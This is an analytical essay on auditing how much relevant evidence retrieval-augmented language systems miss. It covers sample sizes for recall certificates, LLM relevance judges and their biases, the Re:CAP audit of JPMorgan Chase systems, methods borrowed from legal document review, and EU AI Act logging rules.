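For the question with 20 relevant passages, proving that recall is above 50% requires ruling out ten or more misses. That takes about 259,000 labels, and even the best possible method would need 90,000. In an index of 100 million passages, which Joshi and colleagues consider a normal size for company systems, the random sample would have to be a hundred times larger.

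The minimum applies even if the auditor reads every retrieved passage and uses each result to decide what to read next. Sampling more heavily where misses seem likely does not help either. Suppose the auditor reads 300 of the 10,000 highest-scoring excluded passages and 300 of the other 990,000, and finds no misses. Splitting the allowed error between the groups gives an upper limit of about 12,200 missed passages, nearly all of them in the low-scoring group. A single sample of 600 from the whole pool would have given a limit of about 5,000.

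A narrower claim takes far fewer labels to prove. Ruling out ten or more misses among the 1,000 highest-scoring excluded passages takes 259 labels. That would usefully test whether the retriever's cutoff is too strict, but it leaves the other 999,000 passages unexamined.

At the reading speeds that Oard and Webber collected for legal documents, people would need 4,300 to 17,300 hours to produce 259,000 labels, though short passages should go faster. Language models can reduce this work. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, models debated whether each passage was relevant, so the human work for 116,622 labels cost only about $506. At that rate, the human work for 259,000 labels would cost about $1,100, plus the cost of running the models. It is harder to tell whether the labels would be accurate enough.

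Auditors can also estimate the total number of relevant documents, which saves a lot of reading but relies on assumptions. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) lists several ways to do this, such as comparing what two different searches find. That comparison can give a wrong estimate if both searches miss the same kind of document.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) compares rules for deciding when reviewers can stop reading, including a statistical test much like the certificates described here. With a recall target of 95%, that test saved about 18% of the work. A rule based on Chao's estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen, saved more than half. Its recall averaged 96% across past collections, but that doesn't guarantee the same recall on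 the next one.

### Spreading the sample over many questions

Developers rarely need to certify a retriever on a single question, and certifying it on many questions together takes far fewer labels per question. Suppose the retriever answers 1,000 questions, each with 20 relevant passages, which gives a billion excluded question-passage pairs and 20,000 relevant pairs in all. Proving that overall recall is above 50% means ruling out the possibility that the retriever missed 10,000 or more relevant pairs. A random sample of about 300,000 excluded pairs with no hits is enough. That is about 300 labels per question, and the total is not much more than a single question needed.

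In exchange, the auditor gives up any guarantee about individual questions. A retriever that found no relevant passages for 499 questions and all of them for the other 501 would miss 9,980 pairs, which is under the limit. Questions with many relevant passages also count for more than questions with one or two, although missing the only relevant passage may do more harm. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that separate certificates for each question may be more useful for retrieval, but those would again require 259,000 labels per question.

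The certificate also covers only the 1,000 questions in the test. To extend it to everything users might ask, the auditor would have to draw a new question at random for each label. Drawing 300 passages for each of 1,000 questions isn't equivalent, because a retriever that fails on one kind of question is likely to miss several of the passages for that kind together.

These sample sizes are sufficient only if the auditor finds no relevant passages, which is unlikely if the retriever is merely good. With 75% recall, it would have missed 5,000 of the 20,000 relevant pairs. A sample of 300,000 would contain 1.5 of the missed pairs on average, and the retriever would pass only about 22% of the time. Even with 95% recall, it would fail about one time in four. The auditor can still calculate a limit after finding a few relevant passages, but needs a larger sample to reach the same target.

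### Why labels can't both improve and certify a retriever

The guarantee holds only if the developer finalizes the retriever before anyone looks at the audit labels. Suppose an auditor finds two relevant passages in a sample of 300 that the retriever excluded, and the developer adjusts the retriever until it returns both. The sample now contains no misses, but the rest of the excluded pool may contain as many as before.

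Developers can use the two misses to improve the system, but they then need a new random sample to certify it. This applies even if they learned only that the retriever had failed, since that result also depended on the labels. A new sample makes each test valid, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that an inadequate retriever passes. If a developer tests 20 inadequate retrievers, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The paper's remedy is to plan the rounds in advance and divide the allowed error among them.

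If a developer wants to choose among ten settings, the auditor needs 528 labels for each setting, instead of 299, to certify an elusion rate of at most 1% for all ten at once. The extra labels are unnecessary if the settings are nested and the target is fixed. A retriever's cutoffs are nested because its top 50 passages include its top 20, which include its top 10.

The auditor tests the top 50 first and moves to smaller cutoffs until one fails, then keeps the last one that passed. Each test can allow the full 5% chance of error because recall can only fall as the cutoff shrinks. The final choice is therefore wrong only if the first inadequate cutoff tested passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

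Holding the retriever fixed also means holding the corpus fixed, because a certificate doesn't cover documents added after the audit. It also doesn't cover the same documents after a developer changes the chunk size, since that replaces the passages.

### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari relax this for the limit on missed mass. Suppose the person or model assigning the labels recognizes any relevant passage with at least some known probability s. The auditor then divides the limit by s:

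missed mass ≤ excluded share × limit on elusion rate / s

Language models don't always recognize relevant text. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested three small models on Wikipedia articles that people had already judged for relevance, using two sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini recognized 57% of the relevant articles in one set and 64% in the other, and GPT-4.1-mini recognized 61% and 72%. Llama-3.1-8B recognized at least 90%, but it also accepted more than half of the irrelevant articles.

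*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) reports similar figures for phi-4, another small model, which accepted 59% of the passages known to be relevant and 8% of those that people had rejected. None of these models is current. Newer ones may well do better, but an auditor would have to measure that.

If s is 57%, the retriever's limit of 9,900 missed passages rises to about 17,400. False hits raise the limit far more. The two GPT models wrongly accepted about 10% of irrelevant articles, even among those ranked between 700th and 800th in searches. At that rate, a sample of 300 irrelevant passages would produce about 30 false hits. The limit on the elusion rate would rise from 1% to about 13%, and dividing by s would raise it to 23%, or more than 230,000 missed passages.

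People can fix this by rereading only the passages that the model accepted. If they reject all 30, the limit falls back to about 17,400, provided that they would have accepted any relevant passage. In the audit of 1,000 questions, however, they would have to reread about 30,000 passages.

The value of s is also hard to establish, because it has to hold for every relevant passage and the published figures are averages. The retriever and the model that labels the sample might both miss a passage with unusual wording, so recognition could be worst among the passages the audit is meant to find. Human assessors can be biased too. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), if they know or can guess how someone coded a document earlier, the resulting error can't be bounded. They should therefore read the passages blind, as reviewers did under the Broiler Chicken order.

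*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese search collection, found that different experts gave the same document both the lowest and the highest relevance score in 18% of cases. Language models tended to give higher scores than people did.

Generous scoring of unretrieved passages makes the limit on missed mass too cautious, which is fairly harmless. In a sample of retrieved passages, though, it makes recall look too high because the search appears to have found more than it did. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore don't extend their recall guarantee to noisy labels without a further assumption about false hits. For a single question, this error is easy to avoid because several people can read all 50 retrieved passages and settle their disagreements.

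## An audit that asks what the first search missed

Although it takes many labels to prove that a search missed little, a single relevant passage from the excluded pool is enough to show that it missed something. Joshi and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase look for such passages by having a language model write follow-up questions about subjects missing from the first answer. Their method, Re:CAP, needs no answer key, so a company can run it on its own files and its users' real questions.

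### How the loop works

The audit starts after the system has answered a question in the usual way. A language model lists the topics in the answer, then goes through the retrieved documents and adds any topics that the answer left out. Otherwise, the audit would count a topic as missed by the search even when the search had found documents about it and the answer left it out.

The model then writes five questions about relevant topics that aren't on the list. The questions must vary, for example by dropping a condition from the original question or asking for evidence against the answer. Some must include an exact name, date or number from the original question or the answer. The system's own retriever returns up to 50 documents for each question. A judging model compares each new document with the list and classifies it as adding a topic, repeating one or being irrelevant. The cycle stops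 when a round adds no new topics, or when it reaches three rounds or 50 topics.

In one example, a user asked why the share price of Tyler Technologies, a software company, had been falling. The answer covered five topics, including government budget cuts, missed earnings and analyst downgrades. The follow-up questions added three more: a share buyback plan, an acquisition, and risks such as cyberattacks and new regulation. The buyback was a response to the low price, so including it makes the answer more complete but doesn't change the explanation for the fall.

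The audit produces a list of missed topics with the documents that cover them, and two summary figures. The gap count is the number of missed topics, here three. The gap rate divides that by the number of topics on the final list:

gap rate = 3 / 8 = 38%

### Tests on labeled collections

Public test collections with relevance labels show how much the loop finds. On 100 MuSiQue questions, each requiring facts from two to four passages, the loop looked at an average of 238 documents per question and found 90% of the relevant ones. A single search with the same type of hybrid retriever found 77% in its top 500 results. Searching with different queries therefore worked better than reading further down one list.

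The table shows what share of the relevant documents found by the loop were outside the top 500 results of simpler searches. HotPotQA also has questions that combine facts, and TREC-COVID has questions about COVID-19 research.

| Test set | Outside a keyword search | Outside a hybrid search | Outside keyword, embedding and hybrid searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 29.4% | 22.6% | 10.0% |
| HotPotQA | 9.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
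| TREC-COVID | 48.0% | 30.0% | 21.2% |

The second column is a fairer comparison because the loop used hybrid search, though the paper emphasizes the first. On a fourth set, built from only 609 news articles, the keyword search already found every relevant document.

TREC-COVID has about 493 relevant documents per question. The loop found 22% of them, compared with 24% for the top 500 keyword results and 33% for the top 1,000, though it found different documents from the keyword search.

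Three annotators read 123 relevant documents that none of the three simpler searches had returned, to see whether hard-to-reach documents matter. They judged that 78.9% of these documents added information to the first answer, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 86%.

Joshi and colleagues also deleted relevant passages from the first results of 91 MuSiQue questions and checked whether the loop would find them again. The loop recovered at least 98% of them. But they had all originally ranked in the retriever's top ten, so the test doesn't show that the loop can find passages the retriever ranks low. The deletions also lowered the loop's overall recall by 11 to 13.5 percentage points, because a poorer first answer gave the model fewer leads. The audit may therefore understate the failures of a bad retriever.

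Recall was quite repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points over three runs on MuSiQue. The audit made 250 to 500 model calls per question and cost between $0.59 and $2.05, nearly all of it for judging documents. On HotPotQA, using a smaller model cut the cost from $0.59 to $0.13 and lowered recall by only half a point.

### Two systems at JPMorgan Chase

The researchers then audited two systems the bank uses, with 200 questions each. One is a research assistant that searches news, internal research and regulatory filings. The other answers questions from news articles.

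| | Research assistant | News system |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the corpus | about 123 million | about 70 million |
| Documents first retrieved per question (mean) | 10 | 47 |
| Gap rate (mean) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Share of all topics added by follow-up questions | 77% | 78% |
| Questions where the loop ran out of new topics | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Sampled documents that added information | 68 of 90 | 65 of 90 |
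| Median cost per question | $1.68 | $1.79 |

Human annotators read 180 documents that the judging model had marked as filling a gap, and found that 133 (73.9%) added information to the answer. Each document came from a different question, so at least 133 of the 180 answers lacked something relevant that the corpus contained.

That is a low bar, however, because almost any short answer will leave out some relevant fact from a collection of 70 million passages. The annotators also compared the documents only with the answer, so some of the "new" information may have been in other documents that the search had returned but the model did not use.

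The annotators were JPMorgan employees who had not written the paper. They didn't see the judging model's verdicts, but this did little because all 180 documents had the same verdict. Mixing in documents that the model had rejected, as the Broiler Chicken order did with documents rejected by human reviewers, would have shown whether the annotators were too generous and how many gaps the model had missed.

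Joshi and colleagues were also auditing their own employer's systems, and outsiders can't repeat the audit because the files are private. The audit found gaps in nearly every answer, which makes the bank's search look bad but the audit look useful.

### Why the gap rate says little about quality

A gap rate of 0.99 or 0.96 is so close to the maximum of 1 that a much worse retriever would score almost the same. The figures also don't fit the paper's definition of the rate. For the research assistant, the rate was 1 on 189 of the 200 questions, which would mean that the first answers to those questions contained no topics. The first answers to the other 11 questions could have contained at most 50 topics each, or 550 in total, but the paper counts 1,101 topics from first answers.

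The share of topics added by follow-up questions is closer to the definition. But it is nearly the same for both systems, even though one retrieved almost five times as many documents. The 50-topic limit may hide some of the difference, since 40.5% of the news system's questions reached it.

On MuSiQue, the gap rate was slightly higher with hybrid search (0.845) than with keyword search (0.831), even though hybrid search was the better retriever. When the researchers created a large failure by deleting relevant passages, the gap count rose from 3.6 to about 5. But it barely differed between the two retrievers when each returned 20 results (3.97 for hybrid search and 4.00 for keyword search). The paper recommends treating a five-point drop in recall as a real decline, but measuring recall requires labels, which neither of the bank's systems has.

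Part of the problem is that the list of topics grows with the number of questions the model asks. Other researchers fix the list in advance so that they can give every system the same test. *CoverageBench* (2026) lists facts for 334 topics and the documents that contain each fact.

In *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* (2024), Xie, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4 divide 200 complex questions into about 20 sub-questions each and sort these into core, background and follow-up. They then tested You.com, Perplexity and Bing Chat. The pages that the engines cited covered 63% to 67% of the core sub-questions, while the answers covered only 42% to 54%, so the engines lost information both when searching and when reading.

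Xie and colleagues also found that, when choosing between two answers, people tended to prefer the one that covered more core sub-questions and fewer follow-up sub-questions. So a missing topic isn't always a defect, but Re:CAP's gap count gives every topic equal weight.

### What the loop can overlook

The audit can't put an upper limit on how much remains unfound. That would require a random sample of the excluded pool. In the two bank systems, more than 70% of the questions hit the limit on rounds or topics, so further rounds might have found more. A round that adds nothing shows only that its five questions found nothing new. In 43 tests on the collections with few relevant documents per question, the loop found less than a plain search that read the same number of documents, and in 41 of them it had stopped too early.

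The loop also misses whatever the retriever can't find, because it uses the same index. No follow-up question will find a chart that the software failed to parse. On HotPotQA, the loop found 89% of the relevant documents with hybrid search but only 79% with embeddings alone.

A wrong first answer can mislead the audit too. One HotPotQA question was about the nationality of an actor who had starred in three named films. The system named Toma Caragiu, a Romanian actor who was in none of them. Every follow-up question the paper quotes was then about Caragiu, and the search never returned the page about the right actor, Zoe Kazan.

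The gap counts also depend heavily on the judging model. When GPT-4.1 judged the same documents twice, its decisions on whether each document was new matched 94% of the time. It agreed with the newer GPT-5.5 less often (95% interval, 81% to 89%), so a company that upgrades the judge can't compare the new gap counts with the old ones. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues that a judging model is useful for measurement when it has more information than the systems it measures. Here the judge was older than the model that wrote the answers, but it was given documents that the other model hadn't received.

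The judge is instructed to treat further detail on a listed topic as redundant, and to choose "redundant" when in doubt. If a follow-up question found the missing exception in the invented termination clause, the judge could dismiss the exception as more detail about termination.

The judge can also label a document "contradictory", but the software then discards the document instead of counting a gap. The judge used this label once in 149,063 verdicts on the bank's systems. The published instructions don't include criteria for using it, so the low count isn't evidence that contradictions were rare. Contradictory documents are the most likely to overturn an answer, and the audit is poorly designed to report them.

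*Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) includes a prompt that a system uses to complete its own answers. The prompt tells the system to look for gaps in numbered sections, such as subsections 2 and 3 without subsection 1, and to write new searches to fill them. This check could help find missing exceptions.

### Added facts and changed conclusions

Joshi and colleagues didn't regenerate the answers with the recovered documents added to the prompt, so nobody knows how many conclusions would have changed. The number could be small. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the agent recovered much of the evidence it had missed, but its accuracy improved far less.

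A recovered document may not reach the model in normal use. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), a study of an industry system, found that running extra queries improved recall, but that reranking and truncation often canceled the gain.

An auditor could test the effect directly by generating the answer several times with the recovered documents and several times without them, then comparing the conclusions. This would add little to the hundreds of model calls the audit already makes for each question.

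### Audits with an independent answer key

For some subjects, experts have thoroughly searched the literature and published a list of what they found. An auditor can use such a list to estimate recall, which Re:CAP can't do without labels.

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots with web search against 20 new medical reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews. In July 2026, the researchers asked the chatbots to find studies on each review's question and collected 720 answers. On average, an answer listed 39.2% of the studies in the matching review. The average was 63.1% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini listed only about four studies per answer, while the reviews included 22 on average, which limited the share it could find.

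Together, the 720 answers cited 74% of the studies at least once, so the chatbots could find many of the studies that a typical answer missed. The odds that at least one answer cited a trial rose 50% with each doubling of the trial's size. Large trials usually carry more weight in a review's conclusions, so the omissions may matter less than the recall figures suggest, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

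An answer key can also show where a system lost each study. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, compared the research tool Elicit with four finished reviews. On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the original searches found 94.5%. Elicit missed 125 of the 195 publications in the reviews. It retrieved but rejected 34 of these, and the other 91 were not among its first 500 results. At least 76 of those 91 were in the database it searches, so most of the losses happened in the search.

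Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviews had missed, so even an expert answer key can be incomplete. The 94.5% is probably too high, because Lau and Golder could count only studies that at least one of the two searches had found.

Auditors also need realistic questions. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, tested the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which declines to answer if it retrieves nothing. On 1,000 queries from its logs, hybrid search returned at least one document for 72.2%, and HyDE raised this to 86.4%. On keyword-style queries written by a language model, HyDE's advantage was 33 points instead of 14. Real users mostly typed short phrases that matched the articles' wording, so a developer who relied on the model-written queries would have overestimated the need for HyDE. A query counts as covered even if the system returns only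 one of many relevant articles, so the coverage rate doesn't measure how much evidence an answer leaves out.

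## Which review methods transfer to retrieval-augmented models

A lawyer who validates a document review tests one finished search, with a fixed request and a fixed collection. Thousands of documents may be relevant, and the opposing party has a right to object. A retrieval-augmented model runs a new search for every question, and its index may change daily. A question may have only two relevant chunks among a million, and the person who reads the answer usually has no right to see how the search went.

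Grossman and Cormack distinguish vetting a tool, which means estimating in advance how well it will work based on its results in past reviews, from validation, which means checking afterward whether a particular review worked. They compare this to testing a surgical procedure and then examining each patient after the operation, and they say that neither test can replace the other. For a retrieval-augmented model, validating every answer would take far more work than producing it. An auditor therefore has to vet the system on a sample of questions and assume that other questions are similar.

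Even vetting takes a lot of work if it requires a complete answer key. In a 2016 evaluation by a US standards agency, six professional reviewers spent six weeks labeling the Jeb Bush emails almost completely for 34 requests, or about one reviewer-week per request. At that pace, 200 questions would take one person about four years. Methods that don't need a complete key transfer best.

| Method | Does it transfer? | What has to change |
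|---|---|---|
| Stratified recall sample | Partly | Group passages by rank and combine many questions |
| Elusion test | Only as an alarm | Report the number of missed passages, not just the rate |
| Stopping rule with a recall target | Rarely | Use it for small indexes or exhaustive research tasks |
| Blinded expert judging | Yes | Hide each passage's rank and whether the model received it |
| Separate tuning and testing | Yes | Draw new questions for each test |
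| End-to-end recall | Yes | Add stages for parsing, chunking and reading |
| Negotiated protocol | Where someone has bargaining power | Set limits on recall and changed answers |

### Sampling for recall and elusion

In litigation, stratified samples are drawn from groups defined by the reviewers' decisions. A retriever produces a ranking, so the natural groups are bands of ranks: the passages the model received, those just below the cutoff, and the rest of the corpus. Stratified sampling works well near the cutoff, where relevant passages are common enough for a modest sample to include some.

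It works badly for the rest of the corpus. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. A question with 20 relevant passages has too few, so the auditor has to combine questions. If only 0.002% of the passages are relevant, as in the earlier million-passage example, the combined sample would need about 19 million question-passage pairs.

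Combining questions also hides those on which the retriever fails completely. Grossman and Cormack suggest measuring reliability instead. For example, a method could count as reliable if its recall matches that of standard practice on at least 95% of requests. This is a better goal for a retriever than high average recall, but it requires a good recall estimate for each question. If 59 randomly chosen questions all passed, the auditor could claim 95% reliability with 95% confidence. At a week per question, preparing the answer keys would take one reviewer more than a year.

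An elusion test is even less informative here than in litigation, because relevant passages are much rarer. But finding a relevant passage among a few hundred random excluded ones is a useful warning. It suggests that the question is very broad, the judge is too lenient, or the search has missed a great deal.

Elusion tests ignore documents that reviewers rejected, which let one human review report 100% recall when an independent sample put it at 64%. Some retrieval-augmented systems also have a group of rejected material. A reranker discards candidates that the first search found, and a research agent may open a page and then not use it. An auditor should sample these passages separately, because they need a different fix from passages that the search never returned.

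### Stopping at a recall target

Lawyers can also build the recall test into the review. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes one way to do this, Cormack and Grossman's target method. Before the review, someone reads randomly chosen documents until they have found ten relevant ones. The reviewers, who don't know which ten these are, then work down the software's ranking and stop when they have come across all ten.

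At that point, recall is at least 70% with 95% confidence. For recall to be lower, all ten documents would have to be among the highest-ranked 70% of the relevant ones. Because someone chose them at random, the probability of this is at most:

0.7^10 = 2.8%

By the same reasoning, a recall target of 95% takes 59 relevant documents instead of ten. A variant called QBCB begins with a labeled set of fixed size, which avoids the bias that repeated testing can cause while the set grows.

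The rule doesn't depend on how good the ranking is, so it works with any retriever. But the ten relevant documents can be hard to find. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 random documents to find ten. In the million-passage corpus with 20 relevant passages, the reviewer would have to read about 476,000. Many questions don't have ten relevant passages.

A developer with a small index could combine questions and sample question-chunk pairs across all of them. Suppose a company handbook has 2,000 chunks, and an average of four are relevant to each question. About 5,000 random pairs would contain ten relevant ones. The developer could raise the cutoff until the retriever returned each of the ten chunks for its question, which would show that overall recall at that cutoff was at least 70%.

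But the cutoff might turn out to be 300 chunks. Lawyers can often accept a large set with many irrelevant documents. In an antitrust case over airline fares that Grossman and Cormack cite, one defendant's production had 97% recall and 17% precision. The plaintiffs received 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were relevant, and could sort through them at considerable cost. A language model may give worse answers when its prompt contains that much irrelevant text. For retrieval, the rule is therefore more useful for showing that a cutoff is too strict than for choosing a usable one.

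This method works better for a research agent collecting studies for a medical review. That task has one important question, a set of candidates that the auditor can freeze, and perhaps dozens of relevant studies, so reading a thousand abstracts to set a target may be worthwhile.

Simpler rules stop the review after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, such as 50. They require no extra work, but as Stevenson and Bin-Hezam point out, they give no information about the recall achieved.

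### Blind judges, new tests and losses at each stage

Blind judging transfers almost unchanged. The judge shouldn't see a passage's rank, its similarity score or whether the model received it.

Even experts disagree about relevance. In the studies that Grossman and Cormack cite, a second competent team marked as relevant no more than about 70% of the documents the first team had chosen. A good search may therefore score only about 70% recall against an independent expert's judgments. Grossman and Cormack suggest having two equally qualified teams label the sample, then using one team's labels as the answer key and the other's as a control. If the search does as well as the control team, its apparent misses may be mostly disagreements about relevance. Lawyers hadn't yet used this method when their chapter appeared, but a developer could use it with two experts and a few hundred passages.

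The practice of keeping tuning separate from testing transfers fully to retrieval-augmented models. It is harder to maintain than in a legal review, which eventually ends, because a retrieval system keeps changing. New test questions are easy to draw from the system's logs, but someone has to judge new passages each time.

End-to-end recall also transfers well, and it prevents a developer from presenting the result of one stage as the result of the whole system. In a 2013 case about Biomet hip implants, a court thought a review had missed a "comparatively modest number of documents". The search terms alone had kept only about 60% of the relevant documents, according to Grossman and Cormack, and recall for the whole process must have been lower.

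For a retrieval-augmented model, the formula could be:

end-to-end recall = share parsed correctly × share kept intact by chunking × share retrieved × share used in the answer

In an invented example, four successive stages keep 95%, 90%, 75% and 80% of the relevant passages that reach them. The system then uses 51% of the relevant passages, even though no stage loses more than a quarter of those it receives. If an answer needs both a rule and its exception, and the losses are independent, the chance that the system uses both is 26%.

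An auditor can estimate these factors without searching the whole corpus. Experts who know the documents choose, say, 100 passages that answer real questions, and the auditor follows each one through the system. This shows which stage needs repair. It also reveals losses in parsing, which an auditor can't find by sampling indexed chunks. The estimates will probably be too high, because experts tend to choose well-known, clearly worded passages.

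### Models as relevance judges

Reviewing rank bands and random samples requires thousands of relevance judgments, which language models can make cheaply. Their judgments seem to be better for comparing systems than for measuring how much one system missed. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* describes a large comparison in which search systems ranked in much the same order under model labels as under reference labels, including by recall in the top 100 results.

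Agreement was weaker on individual topics. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) also cites a study of Portuguese collections in which the rankings matched on several measures but not on precision or recall in the top ten. Many systems give the model about ten passages.

An LLM judge that scores too high can still rank systems in the right order, because it raises every system's score. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. They gave four small open models passages that human assessors had already labeled for two search evaluations. When the models answered only "relevant" or "not relevant", they rated 19% to 45% of the passages too high and 2% to 11% too low.

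The models' confidence didn't help identify the errors. In yes-or-no judging, it averaged more than 95% for correct and incorrect labels alike. This is a problem for a plan that Saha and colleagues describe, in which people would check only the labels a model is unsure about. Inconsistency may be a better warning sign. When the models compared two passages in both orders, their answers conflicted on 24% to 45% of the pairs. When they gave the same answer both times, they chose the better passage 85% to 93% of the time.

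Yu and colleagues also found that the models gave lower ratings to shortened passages, even when the meaning stayed the same. In an audit, this could cause a judge to overlook a one-sentence exception that might change the answer. The four models had only three to eight billion parameters, so current leading models may do much better. An auditor would have to check this on the system's own documents.

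### Correcting the judge with human labels

An auditor can use a biased judge by measuring its bias. In prediction-powered inference, a model labels a large random sample, and both people and the model label a small one. The difference between their labels in the small sample corrects the result from the large one:

corrected share = model's share in the large sample + (human share − model's share in the small sample)

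Suppose the model marks 12% of a large sample as relevant. In a small sample of 500 passages, it marks 55 as relevant (11%) and people mark 10 (2%). The corrected share is 12% + 2% − 11% = 3%.

This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model is, provided the human labels are correct and both samples come from the same population. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), a French study of a due diligence system, warns that an inaccurate model can still make the estimate less precise. The usual remedy is to weight the model's labels between 0 and 1, so that the estimate relies mostly on the human labels when the model is unreliable.

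*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) tested the method on shopping searches. With 30 human-labeled examples alone, the standard error of precision in the top four results was 4.45. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet lowered it to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human-labeled examples. The model's labels for 60,000 searches cost $946, although 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision. In a live shopping system, combining 100 human labels with 8,400 model judgments correctly identified the best of three search versions, which the model's labels alone couldn't do.

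Divekar validated the method only for precision, which depends on retrieved passages. Recall also depends on the excluded pool, where relevant passages are rare. If one in 50,000 is relevant, 500 human labels will almost certainly include none, and the corrected estimate could be negative. The usual confidence intervals also assume a sample large enough for the errors to follow a bell curve. The correction is therefore most useful near the cutoff. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a version that sets the model's weight separately for each group, which would suit rank bands.

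Another correction uses the judge's known error rates, so an auditor might hope to measure those once and reuse them:

corrected share = (share marked relevant + rejection rate − 1) / (recognition rate + rejection rate − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of relevant passages (its recognition rate) and rejects 90% of irrelevant ones (its rejection rate). If it marks 12% of a sample as relevant, the corrected share is 2.9%. But the corrected share should be 5.6% if the true rejection rate is 92%, and zero if it is 88%. A two-point error in the rejection rate can therefore make a retriever appear to miss nothing or nearly double its estimated misses.

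Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reusing error rates can reverse a comparison. The study used models to grade other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the denominator of the formula was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, even though the judge was the same. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models favored the wrong one with apparently high confidence. Relevance judging could have the same problem if a new retriever returns passages that fool the judge more often. An auditor who compares two retrievers should have people check a sample of passages from each.

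### Who could demand an audit

Better statistics won't help if nobody can make a company run the audit. Most users of a retrieval-augmented model have neither the bargaining power of an opposing party in a lawsuit nor a judge to enforce an agreement.

Large buyers are in the best position to bargain. A hospital or law firm can insist on an audit before it signs a contract, when the seller most wants to agree. It could ask for terms like those in the Cerebras protocol, including notice of model changes, a minimum sample and a duty to correct failures. But the buyer's interests may differ from those of the people the system affects. An insurer that buys a system for assessing claims may not mind if the system misses evidence that favors claimants.

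Regulators could protect those people by requiring the same test of every seller. They can also obtain some records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act lets courts and authorities demand records about the users of online services, though this doesn't give them a right to inspect a search index.

Outside evaluators can query a product and publish the results, but they can't sample the excluded pool without access to the index. They would need a contract, a legal right or the seller's cooperation to get that access.

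The people affected by a decision have the strongest reason to look for missing evidence but usually the least power to do so. They rarely have a contract with the company that built the system, and may not know that the system used AI. If they sue, they can obtain relevant records through discovery only if the records still exist.

### What EU law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The requirement probably doesn't cover an ordinary assistant that searches a company's files.

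The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It also says that most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished.

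Once the rules apply, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a similar duty for organizations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for someone who learns a year later that a system overlooked evidence in their case.

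The Act specifies little about what the logs must contain. They have to help identify risks and monitor the system, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. That list includes the database searched and the input that led to a match, but not near misses, and Article 12 doesn't mention retrieved passages.

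*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the logging duties presuppose a record of the retrieved chunks, their source documents, their similarity scores, the access filter that limited the search and the version of the embedding model. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, since it's hard to investigate a bad answer without knowing which text the model received. But a company could argue that the law's text requires less. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without supporting the human oversight that another article requires.

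An audit of omissions needs more than either reading would provide. The log should also include any rewritten query and the highest-ranked passages below the cutoff, perhaps the top 500. The company has to keep a copy of the index as it stood at the time of the search, or the auditor can't sample what the search excluded. For a research agent, the software could record the probability of each selection.

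Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that even a complete log doesn't make a research agent's run repeatable. An audit that changes the evidence therefore still needs repeated runs.

### An illustrative audit of 200 questions

This invented example combines the methods that transfer. A company's system searches 100,000 chunks and gives the model the top ten. The auditor freezes the system, draws 200 random questions from last month's log and has a language model judge 100 passages for each question.

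| Rank of passage | Passages per question | Judged per question | Judged in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 11–50 | 40 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 51–500 | 450 | 30, at random | 6,000 |
| 501–100,000 | 99,500 | 20, at random | 4,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

People then reread every excluded passage that the model accepted and a random 5% of all the other passages, without seeing the ranks or the model's labels. If the model accepts 10% of the 18,000 excluded passages, they reread 1,800 plus 910 passages, or 2,710 in total. This would take about 45 to 180 hours at the legal reading speeds given earlier.

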